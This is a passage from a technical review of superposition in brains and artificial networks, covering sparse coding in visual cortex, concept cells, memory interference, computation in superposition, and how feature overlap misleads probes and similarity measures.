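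Electrode recordings have given different results. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from V1 and from V4, a later area whose neurons prefer textures, curves and colours. They trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses, then used them to predict its responses to 1.2 million photographs. An exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, is a common benchmark for an efficient sparse code. By that standard, the predicted responses of 315 of 443 V1 neurons and 168 of 205 V4 neurons were not sparse.

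Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues imaged nearly all the cells in one layer, including many that rarely fire, and measured only increases in activity. Electrodes are more likely to detect cells that fire often. Either way, sparse activity alone is not evidence of superposition, since a code with one neuron per feature can also be sparse.

### Neurons with a feature at each end

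Many of the non-sparse neurons fire steadily at rest, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it. For each such neuron, Karantzas and colleagues compared the photographs predicted to produce the strongest responses with those predicted to produce the weakest. The photographs in the weakest group resembled one another about as closely as those in the strongest group did, so one kind of texture might excite a V4 neuron while an unrelated arrangement of curves suppresses it. The group found the same pattern in mice.

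A neuron of this kind could represent two features that rarely occur together, one by firing above its resting rate and the other by firing below it. This is similar to the opposite pairs in the toy models, with the resting rate as zero.

The neuron may instead represent one variable with two ends, as a thermometer does with hot and cold. Other neurons can help decide between these interpretations. If the same two features always appear at opposite ends, they behave as one variable. If other neurons pair them with different partners, the neurons' combined activity distinguishes them. For example, three neurons could respond to three features, A, B and C. The first is excited by A and suppressed by B, the second is excited by B and suppressed by C, and the third is excited by C and suppressed by A. The feature directions are then (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each pair overlaps by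 −0.5 once scaled to length one, and all three lie in a plane, forming the same triangle found in toy models.

Karantzas and colleagues found that an image that strongly excites one neuron often suppresses others, and that images chosen for one monkey's neurons strongly affected neurons in another monkey. So neurons seem to draw on a common set of features. But the group didn't count those features or compare their number with the number of dimensions in the activity. They present the gain in capacity as a hypothesis, and there would be a gain only if the features outnumbered the neurons.

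The evidence is also limited because nearly all of it concerns predicted responses, although some test images did lower recorded firing below the resting rate, as the model had predicted. In V4 neurons, an image's similarity to a neuron's two extremes explained on average 23% of the variance in predicted activity, compared with 4% for randomly chosen reference images. The two features are therefore relevant, but they leave most of that variance unexplained.

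Suppression is also a poor signal over short periods. The monkeys saw 15 images in 2.1 seconds, or about 140 milliseconds per image. A neuron that fires randomly at 10 spikes per second would produce no spikes in a quarter of such intervals, so silence from one neuron is weak evidence that its second feature is present. A readout would have to combine many neurons, which would offset some of the benefit of having each neuron carry two features.

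Face-selective cortex gives a reason to doubt that visual areas have too few dimensions for the features they encode. Karantzas and colleagues cite work by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who described face cells as responding along about 50 shared axes. An area with thousands of neurons has more than enough dimensions for 50 axes, at least for the faces Chang and Tsao tested.

### Looking for better directions

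If features lie along directions that mix many neurons, those directions should be easier to interpret than individual neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using the same method for an artificial network and for brains. Their interpretability index is the average similarity among the five images that most activate a direction, as measured by a network trained to compare images.

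To check the index against human judgement, Klindt and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which people saw images that strongly or weakly activated an artificial neuron, then guessed which of two new images would also activate it. A program that chose the image closest to the strongly activating ones agreed with people moderately well in the early layers, where agreement reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and less well in the later ones. They therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 neurons.

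They found directions by K-means clustering, which groups images with similar activation vectors and uses each group's average as a direction. These directions scored higher than both single neurons and directions from a simple sparse autoencoder. Using 128, 256 or 512 directions made little difference. Adding the activities of two neurons usually lowered the index, but some pairs scored higher together than either neuron alone.

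The same comparison favoured clusters in all three brain datasets:

| Recording | Images | Clusters compared with single units |
|---|---|---|
| 449 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex | 1,379 faces and objects | More interpretable, with groups such as faces, round objects and keyboard keys |
| 159 neurons in a macaque face area | 2,100 grey faces | More interpretable, and closer to the factors found by networks trained to separate them |
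| fMRI of eight people | 9,000 to 10,000 natural scenes each | More interpretable in the person analysed, and more stable across people and sessions |

The face data are the most surprising of these because the original study argued that single neurons represent separate factors of a face. Klindt and colleagues confirmed that some neurons do, but found that clusters matched the factors better.

The paper's results are consistent with superposition, as it says, but they are also consistent with its absence. In the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes, the images that most activate the "green" neuron are green circles, green squares and other green shapes, while the images closest to the average of the green squares are all green squares. Clustering would find sixteen directions in these eight neurons, and the images for each direction would be more uniform than those for any neuron, even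 though the colours and shapes don't interfere at all. K-means also puts each image in exactly one cluster, so it can't show that several features are present at once and still recoverable.

An experiment in the paper's appendix adds to this doubt, because clusters were more interpretable than neurons even in an untrained network. Training shifted what the directions captured from colour towards object category, but it didn't create the gap in interpretability. The interpretable directions may come largely from the images, just as those that sparse autoencoders find in language models with random weights may come largely from the text.

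The brain recordings have their own problems. An fMRI measurement combines the activity of many neurons in a small cube of tissue, so we can't infer anything about single neurons from mixed responses there. The electrode recordings sampled only a few hundred neurons out of millions. The index also ignores suppression. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which builds on the work on dual-feature neurons, points out that the images that most activate such a neuron capture only half of the axis along which it responds. A neuron with a feature at each end could therefore appear to have only one.

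*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), a later paper on the same programme, argues that sparse coding can in theory recover features from superposition. It acknowledges that the true features are unknown, so it uses interpretability as a substitute for checking the recovery directly. Interpretability is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it can't establish how many features a brain area represents.

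### Sparse features from models, applied to brains

Neuroscientists have begun to use sparse features like those that interpretability researchers extract from language models. In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) started from a common method for predicting fMRI responses to stories from word vectors (embeddings). The method predicts well, but its weights are hard to interpret when the embeddings represent more features than they have dimensions.

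In the first section's example, the direction for "is a recipe" equals 0.8 times the direction for "is in French" plus 0.6 times the direction for "mentions a dog". If a spot in the brain responds to recipes, a model that gives weight to French and dogs can therefore make exactly the same predictions as one that gives weight to recipes. Zeng and Gallant converted the embeddings into a longer, sparse list of non-negative "concept atoms", which predicted the responses as well as the original embeddings did. The new weights let them separate the overlapping brain maps for time, space and number.

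The superposition in this study is in the word embeddings. The maps of time and space overlap in that the same parts of the cortex respond to both, which could happen even if every neuron there responded to only one. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain–LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits the activity in each layer of two language models into 16,000 to 32,000 latents and relates them to brain responses. The same caution applies to this paper and to *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), because their latents describe the language models, however well they predict brain responses.

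*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) comes closer to analyzing neurons directly. It applies a sparse autoencoder inside a transformer that predicts an animal's pupil position and running speed from calcium recordings. But the autoencoder decomposes the transformer's internal activity, which may combine signals from the recorded neurons in ways the brain does not.

Neural recordings provide little data for fitting an autoencoder directly to neurons. Autoencoders for language models often train on hundreds of millions of activation vectors, while Tang and colleagues' experiment, large by the standards of the field, would provide only 6,750 per monkey. With so few examples, two dictionaries with thousands of latents might reconstruct the data equally well but contain different features.

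### Cells for Jennifer Aniston

The human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, contains some of the most selective neurons ever recorded. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes implanted in patients with epilepsy. One unit responded to very different photographs of Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and even her written name. Such concept cells look like evidence against overlapping codes, because each seems to represent a single thing.

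A recording session can test only a tiny fraction of the concepts a person knows. Suppose a cell responds to 100 of the 20,000 concepts someone recognises. In a test with pictures of 90 concepts, the cell would respond to none of them 64% of the time, to exactly one 29% of the time and to more than one only 7.5% of the time. Nearly four out of five such cells that responded at all would therefore seem to respond to just one concept.

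In 2006, Waydo and colleagues made a more careful estimate from such recordings, that a typical cell responds to about half a percent of stimuli. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, a typical cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The true number could be lower, because the pictures often showed people and places that the patients knew well, which makes responses more likely, and because electrodes miss cells that stay silent throughout. In the 2005 study, only about one unit in seven responded to any of the roughly 90 pictures. If all cells were equally selective, this would imply a response rate of about 0.17%, or 17 to 50 concepts per cell.

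Even the lower figure means that concept cells take part in a distributed code, but the overlap is small. Two unrelated concepts that each activate half a percent of the cells would by chance share only one in 200 of the cells that each activates. The medial temporal lobe also has roughly a billion neurons, enough to give each of 30,000 concepts more than 30,000 neurons of its own.

De Falco and colleagues found in 2016 that when a cell responded to more than one picture, the people or places shown tended to be associated in the patient's memory. A cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston may also respond to another actor from the same television series. Such concepts may share neurons because they are related, like the chimpanzees and gorillas in Hinton's example.

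## How do networks keep overlapping features from disrupting their work?

Related memories may benefit from sharing neurons, but similar patterns can cause recall errors in an associative memory. When a Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons recalls a pattern, each neuron receives a signal of 1 from that pattern, and each unrelated stored pattern adds or subtracts about 0.03. A stored pattern that has a correlation of 0.2 with the recalled one adds or subtracts 0.2. If the network stores ten such patterns and eight of them disagree with the correct value of some neuron, the ten together contribute −1.2, which outweighs the signal, and the neuron takes the wrong value. Errors therefore occur mostly at the neurons that distinguish a memory from similar ones.

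### Making similar memories less alike

The hippocampus has a circuit that could prevent such interference. Neurons in its area CA3 have many connections to one another, so theorists have long treated CA3 as an associative memory. Some of CA3's input arrives through the dentate gyrus. In a rat, about 200,000 cells from the neighbouring cortex connect to roughly a million granule cells there, and only a few per cent of the granule cells are active in any one place the rat visits. As with the fly's Kenyon cells, this combination of expansion and sparse activity should make similar inputs less alike, which neuroscientists call pattern separation.

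In 2007, Leutgeb and colleagues recorded from rats in a box whose shape they changed in small steps from a square to a circle. Even small changes clearly altered the pattern of activity in the dentate gyrus, although mostly the same cells stayed active. When the rats moved to a different room, CA3 switched to mostly different cells. Neunuebel and Knierim later recorded from both areas at once while they turned nearby and distant landmarks in opposite directions around a circular track. The dentate patterns changed drastically, but the CA3 patterns stayed coherent, as expected if CA3 completes a stored memory from a damaged cue.

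Evidence also comes from behaviour. McHugh and colleagues (2007) removed a receptor that granule cells need to strengthen their synapses in mice. The mice still learned to fear a chamber where they had been shocked, but they had trouble telling it apart from a similar, safe one.

It is less clear that the granule cells do the separating. In 2017, two groups found that many of the cells in earlier dentate recordings were probably mossy cells, a rarer type that often fires in several places. Hainmueller and Bartos then imaged granule cells for days while mice explored virtual environments. The granule cells' activity was stable but not very specific to place or context, while cells in CA1 to CA3 distinguished the contexts well. If that holds generally, much of the separation must happen after the dentate gyrus.

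The evidence in humans is also mixed. Bakker and colleagues reported in 2008 that when people saw a slightly altered version of an earlier picture, the region containing the dentate gyrus and CA3, which the brain scans could not tell apart, responded as if the picture were new. Quian Quiroga argued in 2020 that recordings of single human neurons show no pattern separation, because concept cells respond to the same person in very different pictures and settings. But the tasks differ, because spotting a small change requires separate patterns, while recognising a person in a new photograph requires similar ones.

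### Turning a memory away from new input

New input can also disrupt a memory when the same neurons have to handle both. Libby and Buschman (2021) studied this in the auditory cortex of mice that heard sequences of four chords over several days. The first two chords, either A and B or X and Y, usually determined whether the third was C or C*. Neural activity distinguished the two pairs along one direction while they were playing and along a nearly perpendicular direction later in the sequence.

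Some neurons kept their preference between the openings, while others reversed it. An example with one neuron of each type shows how this rotates the code. Suppose opening A raises both neurons' activity to 1 above average and opening X lowers it to 1 below. After the second neuron reverses its preference, the memory of A becomes (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the original (1, 1). If a new sound that resembles X then adds (−1, −1), the activity becomes (0, −2). Taking the dot product with (1, −1) and dividing by 2 gives 1, so the memory of A is intact. Doing the same with (1, 1) gives −1, which correctly identifies the new sound. Without the reversal, the memory and the new sound would have cancelled to (0, 0).

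The turn does not have to be exactly 90 degrees. If 60% of equally responsive neurons keep their preference and 40% reverse it, the overlap between the two directions is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees.

The angle alone doesn't prove that the cortex turns memories to protect them, because two unrelated codes in a few hundred neurons would also be nearly perpendicular by chance. The effect of unexpected chords is more informative. With experience, the neurons responded more similarly to chords that usually went together. An unexpected third chord then distorted the information about the opening along the sensory direction, but not along the memory direction. But the mice only had to listen, so the experiment does not show that they used this information as a memory.

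Xie and colleagues (2022) found that monkeys hold several items in memory using nearly perpendicular codes. Two macaques saw up to three of six locations light up in turn, waited, and then looked at those locations in the same order. The team imaged more than 5,000 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. During the wait, the neural activity was approximately the sum of separate contributions, one for each position in the sequence. Each contribution lay in its own plane, in which the six locations formed a ring, and the planes were nearly perpendicular to one another. The rings were smaller for later items, which the monkeys also remembered less well.

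Three planes use only six dimensions but can represent all 120 sequences of three different locations. They also keep each location tied to its place in the order, which solves a version of the binding problem. Perpendicular planes avoid overlap by using more dimensions, so this is not packing, but an area with thousands of neurons can easily spare six dimensions.

Recurrent networks, whose activity at each step feeds into the next, do not always separate their memories in this way. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) trained such networks to compare each object with one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. In most of them, the representations of object properties were less perpendicular than in the image network that supplied the input. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes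 another strategy, in a network that had to remember two positions on a circle and output them in order. As the network retrieved one position, it compressed the representation of the other, so the unused position had less effect on its activity.

### Features that wait their turn

A network with too few dimensions can't give every remembered item a perpendicular direction. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*. Their networks receive a number at each step and must output the number they received a fixed number of steps earlier. With a delay of three steps, the network has to hold four numbers at once, the one due for output and three still waiting. A network is in temporal superposition when it represents inputs from more time steps than it has dimensions.

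In the simplest version, a fixed matrix transforms the network's state at every step, so the direction of each number changes as it ages. Suppose the state has two dimensions, and the matrix turns it by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 70% of its length. The output is a ReLU applied to a readout along the direction that a number has at age three. For an input of 1, this gives:

| Age in steps | Angle from the readout direction | Weighted sum | Output after ReLU |
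|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 180° | −2.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (due) | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 180° | −0.49 | 0 |
| 6 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0° | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The network represents four ages in two dimensions and still outputs the number at the right time. Numbers still waiting to be output cause no errors because their weighted sums are never positive. The first false output comes at age seven, when the number has turned a full circle but has not quite faded. If another 1 arrives two steps after the first, the sum when the first is due is 1 − 2.04 = −1.04, so the network outputs 0 instead of 1. Like ordinary superposition, this arrangement works only if inputs are rare.

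Trained networks changed their geometry accordingly. When inputs were frequent, a number's direction turned through only about 90 degrees between its arrival and when it was due. When inputs were rare, it turned through about 270 degrees, as in the example, so that for most of the delay the number did not affect the readout. Networks with a ReLU inside the recurrence could also erase an expired number abruptly, by making its activity negative so that the ReLU set it to zero at the next step.

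The longer a network has to hold features, the fewer it can store. Shi and colleagues report that a two-dimensional network with five input features kept all five when it had to output them immediately, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with a delay of three or more. It either kept a feature for the whole delay or dropped it entirely, because a feature that fades just before it has to be output does nothing to reduce the loss.

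These solutions come from selected small networks, and only about 8% to 54% of the trained models had the geometries that Sharma and colleagues analysed. The best networks with 100 neurons also followed this strategy when they had to remember 75 features for two steps, or 225 combinations of feature and age. But the inputs were independent over time, and the task required only recall.

### Computing with shared neurons

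Most layers also have to combine features, for example to detect a text that is in French and mentions a dog. The obvious method gives each pair of features its own neuron, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the neuron for a pair can compute ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$), which is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how to compute all the pairs with far fewer neurons. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and receives input from a random subset of the features, each with a weight of 1. Its output is therefore the number of its active inputs minus one, or zero if none is active. A readout detects whether a particular pair is active by averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive input from both features.

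Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each has a 10% chance of receiving input from any given feature. About 100 neurons then receive input from both members of a pair, and each neuron serves about 5,000 pairs. With three features active in total, the average readings are:

| Members of the pair that are active | Other active features | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
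| One | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Neither | 3 | 0.03 | 0 |

The surplus comes from other active features that happen to feed the same neurons. Averaging over 100 neurons keeps the readings near these values, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the middle row, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always gives the right answer. Inactive features contribute nothing, so the same 10,000 neurons could serve 10,000 features and their 50 million pairs with the same average readings.

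In the general theorem, the number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, but the power is high. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features, so the guarantee has no practical use at that scale, even if typical inputs need far fewer neurons. When the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer must also handle their cross-talk, and the required width grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors.

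Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every combination of two features readable. A probe that detects "in French and mentions a dog" in a layer therefore doesn't show that training created this combination or that later layers use it.

### Correcting errors between layers

A reading of 0.2 instead of 0 is harmless at the end of a calculation. If the next layer takes such readings as its inputs, however, it adds up many small surpluses, and the errors grow from layer to layer. Rounding can stop this. For a single feature, two ReLU neurons are enough:

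$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.25) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.75)$$

Two neurons can round a feature's reading by giving a combined output of 0 for any reading below 0.25 and 1 for any reading above 0.75, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 1.1 becomes 1. Giving every feature its own two neurons would use up the neurons that superposition saves, so Hänni and colleagues use a random code in which features share the neurons that do the rounding. They argue that a network of width $m$ that alternates between computing and rounding can imitate a logical circuit about $m^{3/2}$ wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 neurons, that would be about 32,000. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument is only a proof sketch and allows failures on a negligible share of inputs.

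Rounding requires a clear gap between a feature's readings when it is present and when it is absent. A weighted sum that gives every input with the feature a higher value than every input without it meets only a weaker condition, because the gap may be tiny. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each meet this weaker condition even though no single layer of ReLU neurons makes their combination meet it.

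### Computing takes more width than storing

Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, computing $m'$ features in superposition takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Storing the same features takes only on the order of $\log m'$ neurons if few are active at once.

A network can need far more neurons to compute with features than to store them, because its weights have to specify the computation. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange a million features into any order. Specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. If the network stores them in a single square matrix of 8-bit weights, it needs at least 2.3 million weights, or about 1,520 neurons. By Vompa's formula, storing a million features takes about 300 dimensions, with two features active at once, an error below 0.5 and a failure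 rate of 1%. For a billion features, the minimum for rearranging rises to about 60,000 neurons, while storage needs about 420 dimensions.

This lower limit applies to a network design that must be able to perform any task in a large family. A single task with a simple structure can need fewer neurons. The limit doesn't contradict the construction by Hänni and colleagues, because computing every pair is one fixed task, and the information about which neurons to average for each pair is in the readouts, which aren't included in the neuron count.

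In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit also design networks that compute exact results. The width of these networks is on the order of $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$, close to the authors' lower limit. The main design allows only two active inputs. To handle three, they make several copies of the problem and divide the inputs among the copies at random, so that each active pair appears without the third input in at least one copy.

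### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

People designed the weights in these networks, and training may produce different ones. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

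Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network represented its inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection added the input to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Mathematically, this is the same as asking a simpler network to produce

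$$y = \text{ReLU}(f) + Mf$$

where $f$ is the list of inputs and the matrix $M$ contains the leaks. A network can lower its loss by fitting part of the linear term $Mf$, without computing more than 50 ReLUs. When the team removed $M$, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that had first trained with it. As they varied the size of the leaks, the advantage was greatest near 0.03, which is also the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single training runs and that nobody has fully explained the original network.

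In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. The network still learned only half of the 100 outputs when trained with the usual squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim also worked on both earlier studies.

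To see why the exponent matters, suppose a network can either make no error on half of its outputs and an error of 1 on the rest, or make an error of 0.8 on all of them. The mean squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so neglecting half of the outputs gives the lower value. With the fourth power, the means are 0.5 and 0.41, so sharing gives the lower value. Every exponent above 2 that the team tried, from 2.5 to 8, produced a shared solution.

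The trained network gave each input a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. When the team placed the activity for one input on the neurons of another, the strongest output was always the second input's. The team also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers, with a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained network. The best possible network without shared neurons had a loss about 26 times as high. These tests are strong evidence that this network computes in superposition, although its outputs were too small, averaging about 81% of the correct size.

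The implications for larger networks are less clear. The shared codewords resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but the network has only one layer and no error correction. Language models are also trained on a different loss, which rewards assigning a high probability to the next token. Even small networks can find other solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks to compute all pairs of their inputs and found dense circuits, in which every neuron contributes to every output, instead of neurons with random subsets. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found signs of error correction for specific features when they disturbed a large language model's activity. That would fit the theory, but a model could correct errors without computing more features than it has neurons.

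### When interference causes mistakes

An attacker can defeat these protections by choosing inputs that combine features in ways that never occur in ordinary data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers with more classes than dimensions and used the class directions to calculate which small change to an input would best turn one answer into another. A standard attack found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. Some agreement is inevitable in a linear network, where the best attack always follows the difference between two class directions. When class directions overlap, however, the attack can also use evidence about unrelated classes, which would have no effect if the directions were perpendicular. Attacks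 designed for one network also worked on others more often as the networks' feature directions became more alike, with success rising from 5% to 98%. But more superposition does not always mean more vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that vulnerability in toy models dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Stevinson and colleagues report the predicted patterns in image classifiers too, but they don't claim that attacks need superposition to succeed. Bereska and colleagues found that training against attacks sometimes increased the number of effective features while making networks more robust, so it remains unclear how much of large networks' vulnerability comes from interference.

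## What does superposition mean for reading a network's representations?

Interference can cause errors in a network and also mislead the researchers who study it. Most methods for finding out what a network represents compare its neurons' activities with something else, such as images, labels or another network's activities. When features overlap, the result of the comparison depends on how the network arranges its features as well as on which ones it has.

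### Strongest stimuli

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's activity changes with one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge. It can't reveal a second feature that the experiment never varied. Researchers therefore often record a neuron's responses to thousands of stimuli and look for what the stimuli that produce the strongest responses have in common. This can reveal unexpected features, but it favours features that have large effects on the neuron's activity over features that occur often.

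Suppose feature A appears in 100 of 10,000 images and raises a neuron's activity by 1, while feature B appears in 1,000 other images and raises it by 0.5. The 100 images with the strongest responses all contain A, so anyone who looks at the top 20 will call the neuron an A detector. Yet B accounts for 10 of every 11 responses and five sixths of the neuron's total activity. Sampling images from the whole range of activity would reveal B.

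The stimuli that produce the strongest response along a direction can also look meaningful when that direction has no special role. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, every direction in the circle's plane is closest to one day, or to two if it points exactly between them. The strongest stimuli for a random direction in that plane may therefore all mention Tuesday.

Something similar may explain why annotators in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. The paper attributes this partly to similar sentences having similar activation vectors. Annotators disagreed more often about random directions (18%) than about neurons (8%), but far more often about randomly chosen sentences (38%). The descriptions also changed with the text. One neuron had three confident but incompatible descriptions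 based on three collections of sentences, and annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. A label therefore deserves more trust if it also fits text that wasn't used to write it.

### Probes that miss features and probes that find unused ones

Researchers use a probe to look for a named property in the activity of many neurons at once. Whether the probe succeeds depends on the kind of readout and on how they score it. In the first section's example, where A adds +1 to an axis and B adds −1, the best linear estimate of A has an $R^2$ of only 0.5. But a linear probe that only detects whether A is present can use a threshold of 0.5, and it is then wrong only when A and B occur together.

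Linear probes fail under either score on some other properties of the same axis, such as whether exactly one of A and B is present. The activity is +1 or −1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. If A and B are equally common, the best-fitting straight line through these points is flat, so a linear probe has an $R^2$ of zero. A single threshold can find only half of the cases unless it also flags every input with neither feature. A probe that first takes the absolute value of the activity makes no mistakes, so the failure of a linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

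A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents "is in French" along (0.8, 0.6) and "mentions a dog" along (0.6, −0.8), and the next layer reads the two neurons only with the weights 0.8 and 0.6. A probe can recover the dog feature exactly, but adding or removing a mention of a dog changes nothing in the next layer.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia models that respond to French text. Shi and colleagues report that disabling one of these neurons raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may hardly use its French neuron, or other neurons may do the same job when it is off.

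Overlap also makes a probe's weights a poor guide for editing. If the layer represents French along (0.8, 0.6) and "is a recipe" along (1, 0), the weights (0, 1.67) read French without interference. Someone who wants to add French might push the activity along those weights until the probe's reading rises by 1, which means adding (0, 0.6). But

$$(0, 0.6) = (0.8, 0.6) - 0.8 \times (1, 0)$$

so the edit adds French and also takes away 0.8 of a recipe. The right edit adds the feature's own direction, (0.8, 0.6), which the probe's weights alone don't reveal.

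### Why similar networks can look different

Researchers often ask whether two networks represent the same things, for example whether an image model resembles the visual cortex. They present the same stimuli to both and calculate a similarity score. Three scores are common:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar a network's activity is for every pair of stimuli, then correlates these similarities between the two networks.
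- Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, subtracts each neuron's average activity and then measures how close the two tables of similarities are to being proportional.
- Linear regression predicts each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other and scores how well the predictions fit.

None of these measures requires the two networks to have matching neurons. Rotating a network's code does not change the scores, but changing the overlaps between its features does. If two features have an overlap of 0.8, a stimulus with one and a stimulus with the other produce similar activity. If the overlap is −0.8, they produce nearly opposite activity.

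Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived how much this matters. (This is not the Liu who studied loss and width.) Suppose two networks represent the same features, and the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. With many stimuli, RSA and linear CKA both approach

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} G^a_{ij}\, G^b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G^a_{ij})^2 \sum_{i,j} (G^b_{ij})^2}}$$

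where $G^a_{ij}$ is the overlap of features $i$ and $j$ in one network and $G^b_{ij}$ is their overlap in the other. Each sum includes every feature's overlap with itself. The values of the features have dropped out, so only the arrangement is left.

Suppose the first network represents the French, dog and recipe features with the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (1, 0), and the second uses the same directions except that recipe is at (−1, 0). The squared overlaps in each network add up to 3 + 2 × (0.64 + 0.36) = 5, and the products of matching overlaps add up to 3 − 2 = 1. The score is therefore 1/5, or 0.2, although both networks represent the same three features with the same amount of interference. The share of total variance that regression explains is only slightly higher, at one third, because the second neuron is identical in the two networks but the first neurons have a correlation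 of zero.

If two networks represent the same $n$ features along independent random directions in $m$ dimensions, their expected score is about $m/(m+n)$. With 1,000 features, that is 0.09 for networks with 100 dimensions and 0.33 for networks with 500. With 1,000 dimensions, there is enough room for all the features to be perpendicular, which would give a score of 1, but random directions give an expected score of about 0.5.

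The scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. By the same calculation, a network with 1,000 features in 450 dimensions scores about 0.20 against a network with the same features in 150 dimensions, but about 0.22 against a network with 450 dimensions that shares only 700 of those features. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in simulations.

### Comparing latents instead

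If overlap lowers the scores, separating the features first should raise them. Liu and colleagues tested this on pairs of small networks that compressed 1,024 known features, of which 32 or 64 were active at once. One network's activity predicted the other's less well as the networks got narrower. Predictions from features recovered from the first network stayed nearly perfect as long as that network was wide enough to recover them. Autoencoders given only the activity, without the true features, did nearly as well.

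The evidence from real models is weaker. The team compared 630 pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs, one layer's autoencoder latents predicted the other layer's activity better than the first layer's raw activity did. However, the team trained the two autoencoders together, with a loss that also required each model's latents to reconstruct the other model's activity. This training already covered part of the prediction task, so the latents' advantage may have little to do with superposition.

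Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) avoided this problem in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* by training a separate autoencoder for each model. All three also worked on the study by Liu and colleagues. One of their scores pairs individual neurons and averages the correlations within pairs, which makes it especially sensitive to mixing. For example, a neuron for one feature has a correlation of only 0.58 (1/√3) with a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two others.

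Toy models with 64 features, trained from different random starting weights, arranged the same features differently. Replacing neurons with latents raised the matching score for models with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for models with eight, possibly because the two smallest models had fewer features in common. In pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, latents raised the score in three of the four layers tested, all except a middle layer of ResNet50.

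Regression improved when one network's latents predicted the other's neurons, but it usually got worse when they predicted the other's latents, probably because the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

Latents also predicted human brain responses better than neurons did. In one person who viewed natural images in an fMRI scanner, the improvement was 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. Three other people showed similar patterns. As with latents from language models, better prediction doesn't show that the brain uses superposition, because the latents describe the image models. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might build new, useful representations instead of recovering the model's own.

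A linear readout that works on one network may fail on another that arranges the same features differently. A low raw score correctly reflects this difference, but it is a poor measure of how many features the networks share. The difference in arrangement doesn't lower the score if both networks use the same one, which may be partly true of brains, since some neurons' tuning for edges and faces is very similar across individuals and species.

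### When is there only one possible dictionary?

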